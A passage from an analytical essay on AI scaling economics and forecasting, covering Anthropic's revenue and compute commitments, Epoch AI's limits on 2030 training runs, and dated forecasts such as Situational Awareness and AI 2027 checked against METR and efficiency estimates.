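The companies' best answer to these doubts is that customers have kept paying. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, while its compute costs were a little over four times as high. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of the year Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. It kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partners' fees and marketing reduced the 85 cents to 66.

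Anthropic has also used up little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz points out that by the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Sceptics who expected AI companies to lose money on every customer were wrong about Anthropic. Its revenue is roughly on the tenfold growth path that Amodei had been too cautious to rely on. Another quarter of 47 per cent growth would raise quarterly revenue to about $25 billion, or $100 billion annualised.

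This growth is good evidence that the capacity Anthropic ordered in 2024 and 2025 was worth buying, but weaker evidence about the capacity it ordered in 2026, which is many times larger. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026. The company expects its growth rate to decline, and it has already slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third.

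The high margin on serving customers also leaves out the cost of staying competitive. At most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. A company could cut that other spending and report large profits for a while, but if leads last only a few months, competitors would soon offer its customers better or cheaper models. Research is therefore closer to a running cost than to a one-off investment.

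Part of Anthropic's revenue also depends on the companies that supply its compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell capacity to Anthropic, invest in it, compete with it and buy its models. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than a tenth. If the large technology companies lost confidence in AI, Anthropic could lose customers and investors at the same time, while still owing the minimum payments on its contracts.

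Stock market investors have seen all these figures and still value Anthropic highly. At the offer price, counting all the shares it may have to issue, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, or about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The Tech Portal cites a fair value of $92 a share from the research firm Morningstar and a two-year target of $155 from Melius Research. Both firms had the same accounts to work from, so most of the difference must come from their assumptions about future growth and profit.

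## Epoch AI's forecast for 2030: whether power, chips and data will suffice

OpenAI and Anthropic can buy only as much computing capacity as suppliers can build. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a single training run could reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, given the likely supply of electricity, chips and training data. That is some 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, as big a step as the one from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to GPT-4. Since then, the supply of power and chips has grown at least as fast as the forecast required. But the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing twice as fast as chip sales, and it can't keep doing so indefinitely.

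### Four limits on a training run

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* extrapolates from the largest training runs of 2024, which used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure that was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs in 2030 would use 4,096 times as much, or about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI looked for physical limits that might stop the trend before then. It left open whether companies would want to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

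For each limit, Epoch AI estimated the supply in 2030, the share that one developer could devote to one run, and the compute this would provide over two to nine months. Most inputs were uncertain, so it gave each a range of values and ran a simulation that drew random values from these ranges many times. The table lists chips in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power based on Nvidia's H100 chip.

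| Limit | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the run | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

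Epoch AI's estimated ranges for power, chips and data all begin below 2 × 10^29, so any of them could stop the trend early. It expected power to do so first, followed by chips.

Delays matter because a model processes its training text in batches, and each batch must pass through the network's layers in sequence before the next can start. A model with 700 trillion parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter, needs 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens. A nine-month run has only a tenth of a second for each batch. If every layer takes at least 120 microseconds, the network can have no more than about 850 layers. Such a run would use about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Slower links between servers reduce the size of the largest possible run, but it is still at least 15 times the headline figure.

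### The estimate for power

Epoch AI calculated the power that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power used for Llama 3 | 16,000 chips × 1,700 watts | 27 megawatts |
| Size of the 2030 run relative to Llama 3 | 2 × 10^29 / 4 × 10^25 | 5,000 times |
| Reduction in power per FLOP of training | 4 × 2 × 3 | 24 times |
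| Power needed in 2030 | 27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 | about 6 gigawatts |

The 1,700 watts include each chip's share of the power used by servers and cooling. In the third row, the factor of 4 comes from more efficient chips, and the factor of 2 from doing arithmetic with less precise, 8-bit numbers. The factor of 3 comes from longer training runs, which spread the same energy use over more time.

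Epoch AI separately projected that US data centre capacity would grow by 15 per cent a year, from about 40 gigawatts to about 90 by 2030. Uses other than AI would need about 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80 per cent of its share for one training run, it would have about 8 gigawatts, slightly more than the run needs.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate because AI gets only the power that other uses leave over. With growth of 10 per cent a year, the total would be 71 gigawatts, and the largest company would have about 3 gigawatts for its training run. With growth of 20 per cent, that company would have about 15 gigawatts.

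The company would have to spread such a run over several sites, because Epoch AI expected single sites to reach only 1 to 5 gigawatts. It thought fast enough links between sites were feasible. Time was a greater obstacle than money. Epoch AI estimated that power would cost only about 40 per cent as much as the chips in 2030, but in 2024 a new transmission line in the US typically took about ten years to complete, new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and a transformer could take two years to arrive.

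### Power and chips two years later

The largest data centres have grown quickly despite these delays. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table combines Epoch AI's figures with more recent ones from its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
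| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 690,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,500,000 |
| January 2028 (planned) | Hyperion (Meta) | 3,700,000 |

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. At the recent pace, a single site would reach that size in early 2029. Growth from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would be slower, doubling about every 11 months, and at that rate a site would reach it in early 2030. Developers can also combine sites.

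The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Comparing this with the growth in computing capacity at the largest sites implies that their capacity per watt has risen by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The 2024 forecast assumed a factor of 1.28 for chips.

AI has also obtained more electricity than the forecast expected. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a central estimate of about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing capacity, these would need about 18 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the US share of AI compute at 72 per cent, which implies about 13 gigawatts there. The 2024 forecast's central path started from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and grew by 47 per cent a year, so it would have reached only 6.5 gigawatts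 by the end of 2025. This comparison is rough, and a national total can hide local shortages.

Chip supply has also kept up. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year and that new chips would be 44 per cent faster each year. Computing power would then grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year, and since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If one developer can get a fifth of all chips, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP requires a world total of about 100 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027.

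The supply of memory and packaging may limit growth in AI chip production. An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and an advanced packaging process joins them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of both this memory and this packaging, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production. AI companies can still get more processors by outbidding makers of phones and other devices, but they already use most of the memory and packaging, so further growth requires new production capacity.

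Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, which relies on the market research firm TrendForce, projects that the packaging shortfall will narrow from about 20 to 10 per cent during 2026, and says memory has become a tighter limit than packaging. Spending has also shifted towards memory. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

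### When training outgrows the chip supply

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's chips would double every year. A run that used 2 per cent of them would use 64 per cent five years later, and a year after that it would need more chips than exist.

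Developers can postpone this by training for longer and by taking chips from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the whole industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

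Progress would continue after that point, because a company that buys the same amount of compute every year still doubles its stock in the second year and increases it by half in the third. But slower growth would delay the training run forecast for 2030. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The forecast of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 400 times as large.

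| Growth in training compute | Time to grow 400-fold | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year (trend since 2020) | 3.7 years | Early 2029 |
| 4 times a year (assumed in 2024) | 4.3 years | Late 2029 |
| 2.5 times a year (growth of chip sales) | 6.5 years | Early 2032 |

Even if growth in training compute had slowed to that of chip sales right after Grok 4, the forecast would be only about a year late. The fivefold trend is less certain than it looks, because companies rarely publish their training compute any more. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the trend may already have slowed without outsiders noticing.

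### Longer lead times

Epoch AI gave another reason to expect a slowdown in 2025. Larger purchases take longer to prepare, because a company that has outgrown the existing supply has to wait for more to be built.

| What the company needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
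| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors unsure of the returns will not fund a thousandfold expansion at once. They are more likely to pay for one step, see what it earns and then decide on the next, so longer lead times at each step slow the whole expansion. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

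A simple calculation gives similar dates. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one, so it adds about a third of a year to the lead time. Suppose the first 2.2-fold increase takes a year and each later one takes a third of a year longer than the one before. OpenAI would then need about 9.3 years to reach a trillion dollars instead of 5.3. If a tenfold increase added eight months to the lead time instead of a year, the total would be about 8 years, and with four months it would be 6.6. Epoch AI mentions both shorter figures in its closing caveats, so 2035 is far from a firm date.

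The argument is about a company's total compute, not the size of a single training run. Epoch AI thought that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if companies gave them a larger share of that total, which would leave less compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. After that, growth in the size of training runs would have to slow too.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show the predicted slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the lead-time argument. Developers now build gigawatt data centres in about two years, at the short end of the range in the table. Anthropic has also signed contracts for many years ahead, instead of waiting to see what each expansion earns. But none of this tests the last row of the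 table, which has the longest delay.

### The supply of text

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contained about 500 trillion tokens of text, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion, and expected that amount to grow by half by 2030. The largest known training sets at the time had about 15 trillion tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, had estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

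How much text a run needs depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters. With r tokens per parameter, the rule C ≈ 6ND gives

D = √(rC/6)

Hoffmann's ratio is 20 tokens per parameter. Many recent models need more tokens per active parameter because they use a design called mixture of experts, which saves compute by activating only some of the parameters for each token. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) estimates that the best ratio may be about 120 when one parameter in 8 is active and 240 when one in 32 is active. The table applies the formula to two runs from that essay and to Epoch AI's headline figure.

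| Training compute | 20 tokens per parameter | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 115 trillion tokens | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 410 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 820 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

By 2030 the web might have 750 trillion tokens, but developers discard most web text as low quality. If filtering removes 80 per cent, 150 trillion tokens remain. The 2 × 10^29 FLOP run would need about 5 passes through this text at Hoffmann's ratio and about 19 at Nesov's highest.

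In experiments from May 2023, which Nesov summarises, training on the same text about 5 times was nearly as good as having 5 times as much new text, and up to 15 passes were still somewhat useful. Repeating good text can also be better than adding bad text. In one test, training twice on the better half of a dataset gave better results than training once on the whole dataset.

These experiments used less than a trillion tokens. A reader of Nesov's essay objected that repetition may help less in much larger datasets, which already contain many versions of the same facts. Nesov replied that new text keeps lowering the loss even if it is unoriginal. Another commenter attributed this to the many rare patterns in the data.

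Epoch AI estimates that images and video together might add the equivalent of roughly 400 trillion tokens, but it questions how much they would improve a model's reasoning.

Models can also generate synthetic training text, and Epoch AI made a speculative estimate of how much compute this would take. Suppose an existing model generates all the text for a new model trained with ten times as much compute. If both are compute-optimal, the existing model has about N/3.16 parameters, where N is the number of parameters in the new one. Generating D tokens would take 2 × D × N/3.16 FLOP. To match the quality of a model trained with ten times the compute, the existing model might have to reason at ten times the length, which would raise the total to 6.3ND. Training the new model takes 6ND, so using synthetic text would roughly double the compute needed. If training compute grows fourfold a year,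 that would delay a developer by about six months.

It is harder to say whether synthetic data would be good enough. Synthetic data works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. In other subjects, a model trained mainly on other models' text may stagnate or get worse. Pretraining losses at OpenAI and Anthropic kept falling through 2026, so a lack of text has not stopped progress. But the published figures don't separate the effect of synthetic data from that of better methods.

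### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Nesov expects money to become the limit before physical supply does. GPT-4's training system in 2022 had about 24,000 chips. By 2028, he estimates, a company could build one about 2,000 times as powerful for $140 billion. Computing power would then have grown about 3.55 times a year, mostly because of higher spending. If that trend continued, the 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

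If spending then stays flat, compute grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which improves about 1.4 times a year. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Nesov adds that natural text will be running out at the same time, and that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities that a model already has. In one set of experiments, models trained this way did better than the original models when allowed a few attempts at a problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. Those experiments used only a modest amount of reinforcement learning.

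Readers raised several objections:

- Chips would get cheaper if Nvidia's profit margins fell. Nesov replied that this could reduce the cost of a training system by 60 per cent at most, which would save less than three years out of more than twenty.
- Factories would keep expanding. One reader estimated that chip production would grow 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, or about 1.56-fold together. Nesov came to accept a similar rate, which moves the date from 2050 to about 2045.
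- Chip research depends on chip sales, so flat spending might slow the improvement of chips as well. This would make the slowdown worse.
- AI progress lags behind compute, because developers need time to learn to use larger systems. If compute slowed sharply by 2029, the effect might not be obvious until 2031 or 2032.

None of these removes the slowdown, and the disagreement is mainly about its size. The argument depends much more on AI falling short commercially. Since Nesov wrote, Anthropic's revenue has reached $17 billion a quarter, which makes a $140 billion system easier to imagine but doesn't show that anyone could pay for one costing $770 billion.

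### Which constraint comes first

In late 2026, chips appear to be a tighter limit than power, and memory appears to be the scarcest component. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, even though chipmakers were selling far more of them than a year earlier. Epoch AI had expected power to run short first. The current ranking deserves little confidence, because the main bottleneck moved from packaging to memory within about a year, and new memory factories could move it again. Power could still become the limit later, since arranging a grid connection can take longer than building a data centre.

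The forecast as a whole is better supported. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 still looks physically possible. If training compute grew no faster than chip sales, the run would probably happen only a year or two late. The weakest part of the case is training data, where Epoch AI's range covers more than three orders of magnitude.

Even if the power, chips and data exist for the largest training run possible in 2030, companies may choose not to carry it out if better methods keep improving models trained with far less compute. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is one two-thousandth of Epoch AI's figure for 2030.

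## Situational Awareness and AI 2027: dated forecasts built on computing power

Some forecasters go beyond estimating how much compute developers could use by 2030 and name the year in which AI will be able to do a particular job. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a series of essays called Situational Awareness that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. Neither deadline has passed, so for now we can check only the predictions for earlier dates.

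These forecasts rely on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a developer has ten times the compute, and its methods need a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown 30-fold. The forecaster estimates how fast effective compute grows and how much of it a given ability requires, then calculates

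years to wait = log(required increase) / log(growth per year)

Past trends can partly guide estimates of how fast computing power will grow, but no scaling law gives the increase needed to reach a particular capability. Each forecaster has had to set that figure another way.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, used biology to make several estimates of the compute needed for AI that could transform the economy. One was based on the human brain and another on the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. She combined the estimates into a weighted average. According to Epoch AI, she allowed a 10 per cent chance that all of them were far too low. Her median date for such AI was in the early 2050s.

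Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the late date mainly to Cotra's growth rate for effective compute. Her assumptions implied 3.6-fold growth a year, whereas Epoch AI later measured 10.7-fold. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the gap in her report, takes 21.6 years at the first rate and 11.7 at the second.

Most of the difference came from algorithmic efficiency. Cotra relied largely on a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She expected slower progress on a broad ability than on a narrow test, so she lowered the figure to about 1.3. Epoch AI later estimated 3.0. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

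When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model, the date moved to 2030. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, counts this in favour of the method on his blog Astral Codex Ten, since 2030 is close to what many forecasters now expect. But agreement with other forecasts doesn't test the method against actual events.

### Aschenbrenner's sum

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. To set the requirement for another jump of that size, he added up the orders of magnitude that separated the two models, then asked when developers would add as many again.

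| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

He left out a third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling". This means changing a model so that it makes better use of abilities it already has, for example by letting it write out its reasoning or use a computer. He thought these gains were about as large as the others but could not put them on the same scale. He cited METR's tests of GPT-4 on tasks that a model carries out by itself. The base model succeeded on 5 per cent of them, the released version on 20 per cent, and a version with better training and tools on nearly 40 per cent.

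Aschenbrenner's best guess of five orders of magnitude is higher than the sum of his estimates for compute and algorithms, which are two orders each. His trend rates also give a total of four, since each source adds half an order a year over four years. He gets to five only if someone builds a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he called plausible, or if the count starts at GPT-4's release in March 2023, almost five years before the end of 2027. With four orders, effective compute grows 10,000-fold instead of 100,000-fold, which is less than even his low estimate of the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

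The forecast needs six assumptions to hold.

| Assumption | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training compute grows about threefold a year | Grok 4, in July 2025, used about 25 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which is on pace, but many strong models used much less |
| Algorithmic efficiency also grows about threefold a year | Estimates vary widely |
| Developers find a way around the shortage of text | Pretraining losses kept falling |
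| Equal increases in effective compute bring equal jumps in ability | Average test scores rise fairly steadily, but many single tests do not |
| Unhobbling turns chatbots into agents that work alone | Largely borne out in programming |
| One more jump is enough to do an AI researcher's job | Untested |

Aschenbrenner was most clearly right about unhobbling. Three months before OpenAI released o1, he predicted that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, check their work and reason at length. Based on a study of the board game Hex, he guessed that letting a model think 10,000 times as long might improve it as much as using 1,000 times the pretraining compute.

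The final assumption has the least support. Aschenbrenner concedes that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". GPT-4 could pass exams that most high-school students fail, but it could not carry out a month-long project, so its place on a scale of school years depends on the tasks chosen. The calculation also gives no evidence that a researcher is one jump above a high-school student rather than two.

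Such an error could shift the date by much more than a few years. Aschenbrenner expects a "slow slog" after the early 2030s, when spending can grow little faster than the economy and chips are already specialised for AI. If effective compute then grew by a third of an order of magnitude a year, three missing orders would take nine years, compared with three at the current pace. He concludes that if AI able to replace researchers does not arrive within five to ten years, it may be a long way off.

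### AI 2027 and its grades

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. The scenario is detailed in order to make concrete predictions, even though a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that the scenario's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

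Seven of the 15 individual quantitative predictions in AI 2027 that its authors later graded are about compute. The scenario's pace also depends on OpenBrain, its fictional AI company, using its models to speed up the research that produces better models.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with events. They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

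| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Compute was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run. The authors thought that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, though they were very unsure. AI's speed-up of research was well behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speed-up. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be one of the graders says that revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario.

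The figure of 65 per cent is an average over categories, chosen so that compute, with almost half of the predictions, would not dominate. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. In the scenario, AI automates programming about 21 months after publication and reaches superintelligence after about 33 months. Dividing these times by each estimate of the pace gives the following dates.

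| Pace | AI automates programming | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The authors expect compute and the research workforce to grow more slowly, so they move the period in the last row to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In February, Kokotajlo's own median for automated programming was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In a later 2026 update, AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates slightly earlier.

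Forecasters rarely publish predictions this specific and then grade them. Still, good grades on the 2025 predictions are weak evidence about 2027, because the scenario's main claim is that research will accelerate sharply once AI can do most of it. A forecaster who expected progress to continue without accelerating could have made many of the same predictions for 2025.

Other experts expect a much longer wait. In a June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute gave median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with outstanding forecasting records, assuming it arrives before 2100. The gap is partly due to definitions, since the institute requires AI to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas Aschenbrenner requires it to do an AI researcher's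 job. The institute has acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert underestimates progress.

In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher near-term benchmark scores. These beliefs don't have to go together, since someone may expect scores to rise sharply and still think the tests are a poor guide to real work.

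### The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon

With the main events still ahead, people check dated forecasts mostly against two measures. Because it combines many tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index can keep tracking progress after models outgrow any one of them. It rests on a formula in which a model's expected score depends on its capability, c, and the test's difficulty, d:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

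Here s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models take overlapping sets of tests, a computer can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, even though no model has taken every test.

The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. This trend is steady enough to extend, but a point on the index doesn't correspond to any amount of useful work, so a forecaster has to decide which score would mean that AI can replace a researcher. The index is also biased towards checkable tasks, because the tests it is built from are.

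METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. For uses that need more reliability, METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter.

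In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR reported that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Others have since estimated a doubling time closer to four months. By May, the best models had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure became least informative as the forecast dates approached.

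It is also unclear how long a horizon AI 2027's scenario requires. In the authors' 2025 model, a central trajectory that matches the scenario's pace has an 80 per cent horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026. In their newer model, the same pace requires a horizon of about a year. The grade for 2025 also depends on the choice of curve. Measured progress was 1.04 times as fast as that central trajectory, but only 0.66 times as fast as a curve the authors first published, which contained an error.

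### Efficiency and compute rose together

The hardest problem for all these forecasts is that nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually measure how much performance has improved, use a scaling law to subtract the part due to compute, and call the rest algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate technological progress, as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital.

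The method works poorly when compute and efficiency rise together, as they have for more than a decade. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Efficiency may grow with time, because researchers keep having ideas, or only with compute, so that every fivefold increase in compute brings a threefold gain in efficiency. Both explanations fit the past equally well, but if compute growth slows, efficiency would keep tripling every year under the first, while its growth would also slow under the second.

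| Growth in compute per year | Years to a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute, if efficiency follows time | If efficiency follows compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (recent trend) | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 2.5 times (growth of chip sales) | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| None | 10.5 | Never |

Published estimates of efficiency growth also disagree, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
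|---|---|---|
| Cotra | An assumption about a broad ability | 1.3 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | A fixed score in image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times |
| Aschenbrenner's trend | Image and language models | 3.2 times |
| Aschenbrenner's price comparison | Cost of scoring about 50% on a mathematics test | about 25 times |

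The last row comes from two falls in the price of running models, one 20-fold and one 30-fold, in less than two years. Better algorithms account for only part of any such fall. The older model in this comparison had to attempt each problem 64 times. Aschenbrenner warns that such savings may not carry over to training. Astral Codex Ten also reports that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones.

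Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the gains one invention at a time. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured the compute each needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made the models 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard type of language network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

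They then compared LSTMs with transformers, the design behind GPT and Claude, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's split of compute to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times |
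| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The total is equivalent to a gain of 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it comes from the improvements in the first two rows, whose benefits grow with compute. At 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements together might give a gain of only about 20 times. If so, a developer with a small budget would have gained less over a decade from better algorithms than from better chips.

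This also makes the rate of progress depend on the starting point. When each modern transformer in a series is trained with more compute than the last, their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. Someone who extends the 63 per cent trend into the future is counting inventions that developers have already used.

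Gundlach's evidence has the same weakness as Kaplan's because it extrapolates from very small models, in this case with at most 29 million parameters. The result also depends heavily on the slope for LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale well. The study did not test the effect of better training data, which might explain much of the remaining gap between its result and the estimate of 22,000. But another critic, Whitfill, reached a similar conclusion. According to Gundlach and colleagues, he argued that correcting for the link between compute and measured efficiency could cut that estimate by about a factor of ten.

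### Small models that overtake large ones

Newer, smaller models often beat older, larger ones, which seems at first to conflict with the idea that progress favours large scale. Aschenbrenner notes that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to the original GPT-4 at between 1/57 and 1/85 of the price. Earlier, training on human preferences made a small model as popular with raters as a model more than 100 times its size that lacked such training.

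A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train, which partly explains how small models can outperform larger ones. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3 took with its 175 billion parameters. Such models can therefore benefit from methods that work best with a lot of compute. Other small models do better because of later training, which Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling and doesn't include in his sum.

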